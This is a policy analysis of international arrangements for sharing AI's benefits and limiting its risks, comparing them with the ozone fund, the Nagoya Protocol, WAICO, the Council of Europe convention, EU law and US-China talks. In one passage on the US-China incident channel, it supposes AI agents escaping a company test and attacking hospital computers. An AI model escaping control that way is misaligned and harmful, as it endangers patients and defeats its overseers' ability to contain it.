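The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 covers genetic resources, such as a plant compound that becomes a drug. A user needs the consent of the country of origin, where its law requires this, and must share the benefits on "mutually agreed terms". The protocol sets no rate and has no common fund to collect what users owe. Members meet as equals, but companies' payments are set in individual contracts rather than by the members.

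Nobody can reliably total the money countries have received because many contracts are private, but the known payments are small. In one of the better cases, South Africa's rooibos tea industry agreed to pay the Khoi and San peoples, whose knowledge of the plant it had used, 1.5% of the price farmers receive. The first yearly payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand, or roughly $700,000. South African law secured the agreement, and the industry couldn't easily move because rooibos grows commercially only in South Africa. A drug company, by contrast, can often choose another plant or work from a database.

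In February 2025, countries launched the Cali Fund under the Convention on Biological Diversity to share the benefits of genetic sequence databases. The fund asks large companies that profit from this data to contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, but payment is voluntary in most countries. Nine months after the launch, the only reported contribution was $1,000 from a British start-up.

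### What separates the cases

The table compares the five arrangements that have had time to produce a result. The ratings are rough judgements.

| | Ozone fund | Seabed rules of 1982 | Influenza framework | COVAX | Nagoya Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could payers see a limit to the cost? | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | No, each contract differed |
| Did paying serve the payers? | Strongly | No | Yes | Less than buying for themselves | Rarely |
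| Was there a substitute for what poorer states gave up? | Yes, other refrigerants | They gave up nothing | They gave up nothing lasting | They gave up nothing | They gave up exclusive use |
| Was payment compulsory? | Yes, on the UN scale | Yes, on paper | Yes, by contract | No | Only by contract or national law |
| What could poorer states withhold? | Their own cuts | Very little | Virus samples | Very little | Access to plants |
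| What arrived? | $3.90 billion by 2025 | Nothing | Yearly payments, with the doses untested | Under half the doses on time | Small sums |

Five cases can't prove which condition matters most, especially since the ozone fund met all of them. Compulsory payment isn't enough by itself, because the seabed rules required it and the countries that would have had to pay rejected them. Leverage without a definite claim doesn't achieve much either, as countries with rare plants have found. The pattern that fits best is that countries paid when they had no other way to get what they wanted.

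Substitutes can help or hurt a bargain. Safer refrigerants helped by making it cheap for India to give up CFCs, but published gene sequences hurt by making it easy for companies to do without Indonesia's samples.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Complying with an AI treaty has costs that a fund could put a limit on. Members would need staff to register chips, inspect data centres and test models. If 100 countries each needed $5 million a year for this, the total would be $1.5 billion over three years, about twice what the ozone fund will have for 2027 to 2029. A fund could also buy up large chip clusters and set a cut-off date, as the ozone committee did, so that nobody bought chips just to sell them to the fund.

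The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that rich countries will pay for poorer ones to comply with a treaty, but hardly any evidence that they would share AI's gains or compensate countries for losing the chance to reach the frontier. The protocol's committee took eight years to agree on costs for equipment that engineers could inspect. Agreeing on the value of an AI company that India would have built is harder, because there is nothing to inspect. Sharing AI's gains also has no set limit on cost. Even an extra dollar a day for everyone in extreme poverty would cost up to about 1,300 times the ozone fund's new yearly budget.

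Donors have more to gain from helping some countries than others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) points out that a state with enough at stake may provide a public good whatever others contribute, as the United States had reason to do for the ozone layer. Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good, but access to a company's model isn't, because the company can exclude anyone. The United States might therefore pay for inspectors in every country with large data centres but have no comparable reason to pay for chatbot access in Malawi. Support can also fade once the donors' own problem shrinks, as support for cheap satellite service did under Intelsat.

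Most current uses of AI have substitutes. A clinic that can't use a model above the training cap can use one below it, much as a factory can switch refrigerants. But the most valuable future uses may have no substitute. Helping countries comply could also be riskier than it was for refrigerants. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures may advance AI capabilities or require advanced capabilities, so training people to test dangerous models could teach them some of what they need to build one.

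A treaty could make payments compulsory by using the UN scale of assessments, which assigns 22% of the UN's regular budget to the United States and about 20% to China. Agreeing on who would pay and who would receive would be harder. Under the Montreal Protocol, China is an Article 5 (developing) country and receives money from the protocol's fund. The US Congress seems very unlikely to vote for an AI fund on those terms.

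With a few exceptions, poorer countries have the least to withhold. India has a huge market, and the Gulf states have money, energy and sites for data centres. Most others have already lost control of what they contributed, because AI companies took their citizens' writing from the internet, much as vaccine makers can now take a sequence from a database. A treaty could give them leverage, for instance by requiring 60 ratifications, 20 of them from low-income and lower-middle-income countries, before it took effect. But that rule would also let them delay limits that might be urgent, and it wouldn't stop the United States and China from making a separate deal, as the industrial states did with their own seabed laws.

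The protection in Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol may be easier to copy. Under an AI version, a member that hadn't received its promised inspectors or model access could notify the treaty's technical body. Until the members had met, it would face no penalty for registering its chips late. This protection couldn't extend to the cap on training. A country that gives up CFCs late slows the ozone layer's recovery slightly, but one training run above the cap might do harm that no later payment could reverse.

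## What governments have agreed on AI benefits and risks

Governments have signed two treaties devoted to AI. One founded a Chinese-led organisation focused mostly on access to AI, and the other, from the Council of Europe, protects people's rights against harmful uses of AI. Neither is known to limit how powerful a system anyone may build, or to require a frontier AI state to share anything specific. Most other international agreements on AI are voluntary, and one of the most recent is unwritten.

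### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries as founders. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia among them. The total later reached 38. The Business Times' opinion article *Waico* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the first 29.

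China ratified the agreement first, on 6 November. Russia's government accepted it later that month, and Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date it takes effect. That date may apply only to the Russian decree, since the other founders need their own approvals.

WAICO is meant to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", so its aims cover both benefits and risks. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body that coordinates communications among former Soviet states, its objectives include wider access to AI technology and the promotion of safe and ethical systems. Its main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems compatible and supporting open-source AI. But these accounts mention no limit on training, no duty to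 test models, no scale of contributions and no penalty. China has publicised the organisation widely without giving a funding figure. The ozone fund, by contrast, began with a three-year budget and a formula for who would pay.

WAICO could still help its members. In Laos, for example, a WAICO project could collect text in Lao, which AI developers have little of, and use it to adapt an open Chinese model, at little cost to China. If the project stopped, Laos could complain at a WAICO meeting, an option that customers of American companies don't have. But Laos apparently couldn't claim a particular sum or service.

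China would gain influence. According to the Business Times article, WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without official authority, and standards are one way to do that. If Lao ministries adopted standards that Chinese products already met, Chinese suppliers would have an advantage over American ones. The American export programme seeks a similar advantage through trade.

Members are still asking for access. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing in November, an Iranian official called for fair and affordable access to AI infrastructure, computing power and models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China can supply models more easily than chips. In remarks reported that month in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), US Treasury Secretary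 Scott Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200. He also thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips, though he has an interest in presenting export controls as a success.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention imposes legal duties to address AI's risks. Each party must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A party can apply the convention's rules directly to other companies or address the risks by other means. Each party must also have a system for assessing and reducing AI's harms, and must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban.

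These duties would do little to slow the development of more powerful AI. The convention exempts research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. It also excludes national defence, and parties needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security. A company could therefore train a model a hundred times larger than today's without breaching the convention, though a police force that used the model to pick suspects by ethnicity might well put its government in breach.

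The convention has no fund and no access clause. It encourages parties to help other states act consistently with its terms and calls for digital literacy at home. Parties enforce it by reporting to one another at a regular conference and settling disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means. The United States signed it in 2024, under President Biden, but unlike the European Union, it has not ratified it.

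The convention and WAICO differ on which states should join. The convention's preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values (Council of Europe, *Рамкова конвенция на Съвета на Европа за изкуствения интелект*, Bulgarian translation). The WAICO agreement emphasizes participation without conditions tied to political systems or values, according to the Tehran Times.

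Georgia has signed both treaties. If it ratified them, it would have duties about AI's risks under the convention and might receive benefits through WAICO. Neither treaty depends on the other, so together they don't form a grand bargain. Georgia could ignore the convention and keep whatever WAICO gave it, and it would still be bound by the convention if WAICO gave it nothing.

### The nearest thing to a combination

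European Union law comes closest to combining binding rules on risk with a material benefit. Under the AI Act, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

Under separate legislation, the EU and its members jointly buy supercomputers and give researchers and start-ups time on them. The EU pays up to half the cost of those built for AI, and Bulgaria, one of the poorest members, is to host one. Bulgarian start-ups can apply for computing time they couldn't afford to buy, but their government is bound by the AI Act whether or not any of them succeeds.

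The EU is a weaker precedent for a world treaty than it appears. It doesn't ban training above any threshold, and its members didn't accept the AI Act in exchange for computers. Start-ups compete for computing time and have no right to a fixed amount. The EU also had a common budget, a court and decades of transfers from richer to poorer members before it passed the AI Act or the law giving start-ups access to its computers. It shows that one set of institutions can regulate AI and share the means of developing it, but a world treaty would have to build those institutions first and include the United States and China.

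### New Delhi and the United Nations

The New Delhi Declaration, which closed India's AI summit in February 2026, has much wider support than either treaty. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States and China. It promotes secure and trustworthy AI and refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which aims to widen access to basic AI resources. The charter, like the declaration, is voluntary, so a developing country would have no legal claim to payment from a government that ignored it.

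The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies to study and discuss AI in an August 2025 resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other groups, with the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Its agenda covers benefits as well as risks, since it includes both safe AI and the gaps between countries' capabilities, but the meeting ends in a summary by the chairs that isn't binding. Neither body covers military uses.

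When the Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the panel's members, 117 countries were in favour and only the United States and Paraguay were against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. If Washington objects this strongly to a body that can only write reports, it would object much more to one that could inspect data centres.

The UN's most concrete plan for sharing AI's benefits is a fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. An advisory body proposed one in 2024, and in February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion. Contributions would be voluntary, and it is unclear how much governments have pledged. The resolution that created the panel and the Dialogue didn't create the fund.

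Three billion dollars would buy about 97,000 H100 chips at the 2025 price, enough for roughly a hundred national centres with a thousand chips each, not counting buildings, electricity or staff. The sum is more than four times the ozone fund's budget for 2027 to 2029. It would make a visible difference to a country such as Malawi, but spread over everyone in extreme poverty it comes to about $4 each, once. African governments have asked for far more. At a meeting in Kigali in April 2025, they announced plans for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. That figure, also a target, would combine public, private and philanthropic money.

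### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two leading states, the United States and China, have discussed AI risks mostly with each other. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House calls the accompanying talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, while China called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement.

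A channel for reporting incidents could prevent a war without limiting AI. Suppose AI agents escaped from a test at an American company and began attacking hospital computers in Shanghai. A quick call might stop the Chinese government from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But the channel wouldn't have stopped the company from running the test, and it wouldn't help a hospital in a third country that the same agents reached.

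The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added a commitment about military uses. Bessent told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but in the same interview he described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The narrower rule would let a drone choose its own targets after a general orders an attack, which the broader rule would probably forbid. Without a written text, each government can later claim that it agreed to the version it prefers.

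China's account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Chinese state media, Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, goes further and describes an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent's interview doesn't support anything that broad, so the claim deserves caution. The BigGo article also says the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into its definition, which a treaty limiting it would need.

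The agreement extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment also covers other weapons, but it concerns how armies use AI and does not restrict companies from developing it.

Neither leader publicly traded access to technology for this restraint. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Bessent said that competition with China wouldn't affect the military agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that AI chips and export controls remained in dispute. Tariffs, farm exports and AI were all on the agenda, so the leaders had many concessions they could have traded. A further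 meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The table compares the agreements. Where it gives no budget or penalty for WAICO, that reflects the public accounts of its founding agreement.

| | Legal force | Who takes part | On risk | On benefits | Money | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO agreement | Treaty, ratified by China | 38 signatories, without the United States | Safe AI as an aim | Wider access as an aim | None reported | None reported |
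| New Delhi Declaration | None | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary charter on access | No duty to pay | None |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Resolution that sets up the bodies but doesn't regulate AI | All UN members may join the Dialogue | Assessment and discussion | Discussion | A separate voluntary fund, with a $3 billion target | None |
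| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not yet ratified by the United States | 21 signatories by June 2026 | Duties to protect rights, with most research exempt | Encouragement to help other states | No fund | Reports to other parties |
| US-China dialogue | None | Two | Contact about incidents, humans in military decisions | None | None | None |
| EU law | Binding | 27 members, and companies selling there | Duties on the most capable models | Shared computers | EU and national budgets | Fines and courts |

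### Whether risks and benefits belong to different forums

These agreements seem to follow a pattern. The leading states talk to each other about accidents and testing, while promises to share benefits come from large gatherings that set no limits on development. The talks between leading states include the US-China dialogue and a network of government AI safety institutes that the United States convened in San Francisco in 2024 to work on testing methods. The large gatherings include New Delhi, WAICO and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic grouping that includes China, Russia and India. The SCO's text on AI, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, offers support for members' AI investment projects "on a voluntary basis".

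The pattern has a simple explanation. Only a few states can cause an accident with frontier AI, so they gain from talking to each other and don't need countries such as Malawi to take part. Every government likes a promise of wider access, and a promise without a specific sum attached is easy to sign.

But developing countries have taken part in talks about frontier risk when invited. The first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, was about the dangers of the most advanced models. Its declaration had the support of 28 countries, including the United States, China, Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil. Kenya also joined the network of safety institutes. The Bletchley Declaration wasn't binding, though, so it doesn't show that a broad forum can limit anyone.

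The Council of Europe's convention is a more serious exception, because it imposes binding duties and dozens of countries negotiated it, including the United States, Japan, Argentina and Mexico. It deals with harm to people whom AI systems judge or monitor, a kind of harm that governments had long regulated in other ways. That may be why they could agree on it without settling who should build the largest models.

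Access has also come up in talks between the United States and China, mostly as a complaint. At their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. The Chinese complaint is in a sense about benefits, since Beijing most wants chips that it can't freely buy. A deal that loosened chip controls in return for verified limits on training would be a form of issue linkage. It would also be closer to sharing power than to sharing benefits, which helps explain why Washington treats chips as a separate matter.

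China departs from the pattern by leading an organisation devoted largely to access to AI. A frontier state can evidently see an advantage in promising benefits to the world. But China chose a forum that the United States, its main competitor, hasn't joined, so the promise doesn't bind the United States or require anything in return.

Changes in American policy may explain some of the pattern better than the size of the forums. Under Biden, the United States helped launch the network of safety institutes and signed the convention. In February 2025, a few weeks into Trump's second term, it refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about 60 countries, including China, supported. Britain didn't sign either. A year later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. There are too few cases to separate these influences, and a new president could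 change the pattern even if no country's interests changed.

### What governments say they would refuse

The United States has been the clearest about what it won't accept. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed and wouldn't allow "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

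Taken literally, Trump's position would rule out Miotti's training cap as well as any levy to share profits, so removing the benefit clauses, as supporters of a narrow treaty suggest, wouldn't satisfy it. In practice the administration has been less absolute, since it made a promise about military AI on the same day as Trump's speech. It seems willing to exchange promises directly with a rival, provided no international body can tell it what to do. Wagman's pact between the two countries might be acceptable on those terms if each government did its own monitoring. A technical body that could inspect American data centres almost certainly wouldn't be.

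Beijing objects mainly to other countries' restrictions. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary on WAICO in the state-run Economic Daily, criticises "certain countries" for building digital walls and exclusive technology "small circles", and warns that cutting countries off from one another would magnify the risks. Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and in July he offered to help developing countries with their AI capabilities. The Business Times article adds that he opposes stretching the idea of national security to cover AI, and interprets this as a rebuke to American policy.

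O'Keefe's coalition would deny chips to non-members, so unless China belonged to it, it would be the kind of exclusive group that Beijing condemns. The MIRI draft should be easier for China to accept, because it would give Beijing a veto on the Executive Council and bind the United States to the same ceiling. But Chinese officials' support for keeping AI under human control doesn't mean they accept a ceiling, and foreign inspectors would see much more of China's industry than they can now. Beijing also prefers open-source AI, and a treaty that banned publishing the weights of powerful models would take away one of the main things China offers poorer countries.

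Developing countries hold different positions. Iran's representative at the WAICO summit objected to technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures", a common diplomatic term for sanctions. Iran is under heavy American sanctions and was recently at war with the United States, so its complaint isn't typical. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at WAICO's launch and said the organisation could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Guterres argued at the same event that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He wasn't speaking for any government, but many poorer countries also want a say in how AI is governed.

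India matters most here because it has a large market and thousands of AI engineers. Its national AI guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "Innovation over Restraint", which says that responsible innovation should come before cautionary limits when other things are equal. The guidelines govern India's own policy and don't commit it to refusing a treaty, but they suggest that India would want a lot in return for accepting a training cap, as advocates of a bargain would predict.

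These positions leave little room for a treaty with binding terms on both sharing AI's benefits and reducing its risks. The United States would oppose a fixed duty to share the benefits, and many other governments would see limits on AI without access to it as similar to the "small circles" that Beijing describes. Equal limits on the United States and China, monitored by the two governments themselves, would avoid some of these objections. Poorer countries would then depend on a voluntary fund, and the United States and China would no longer need them to sign.
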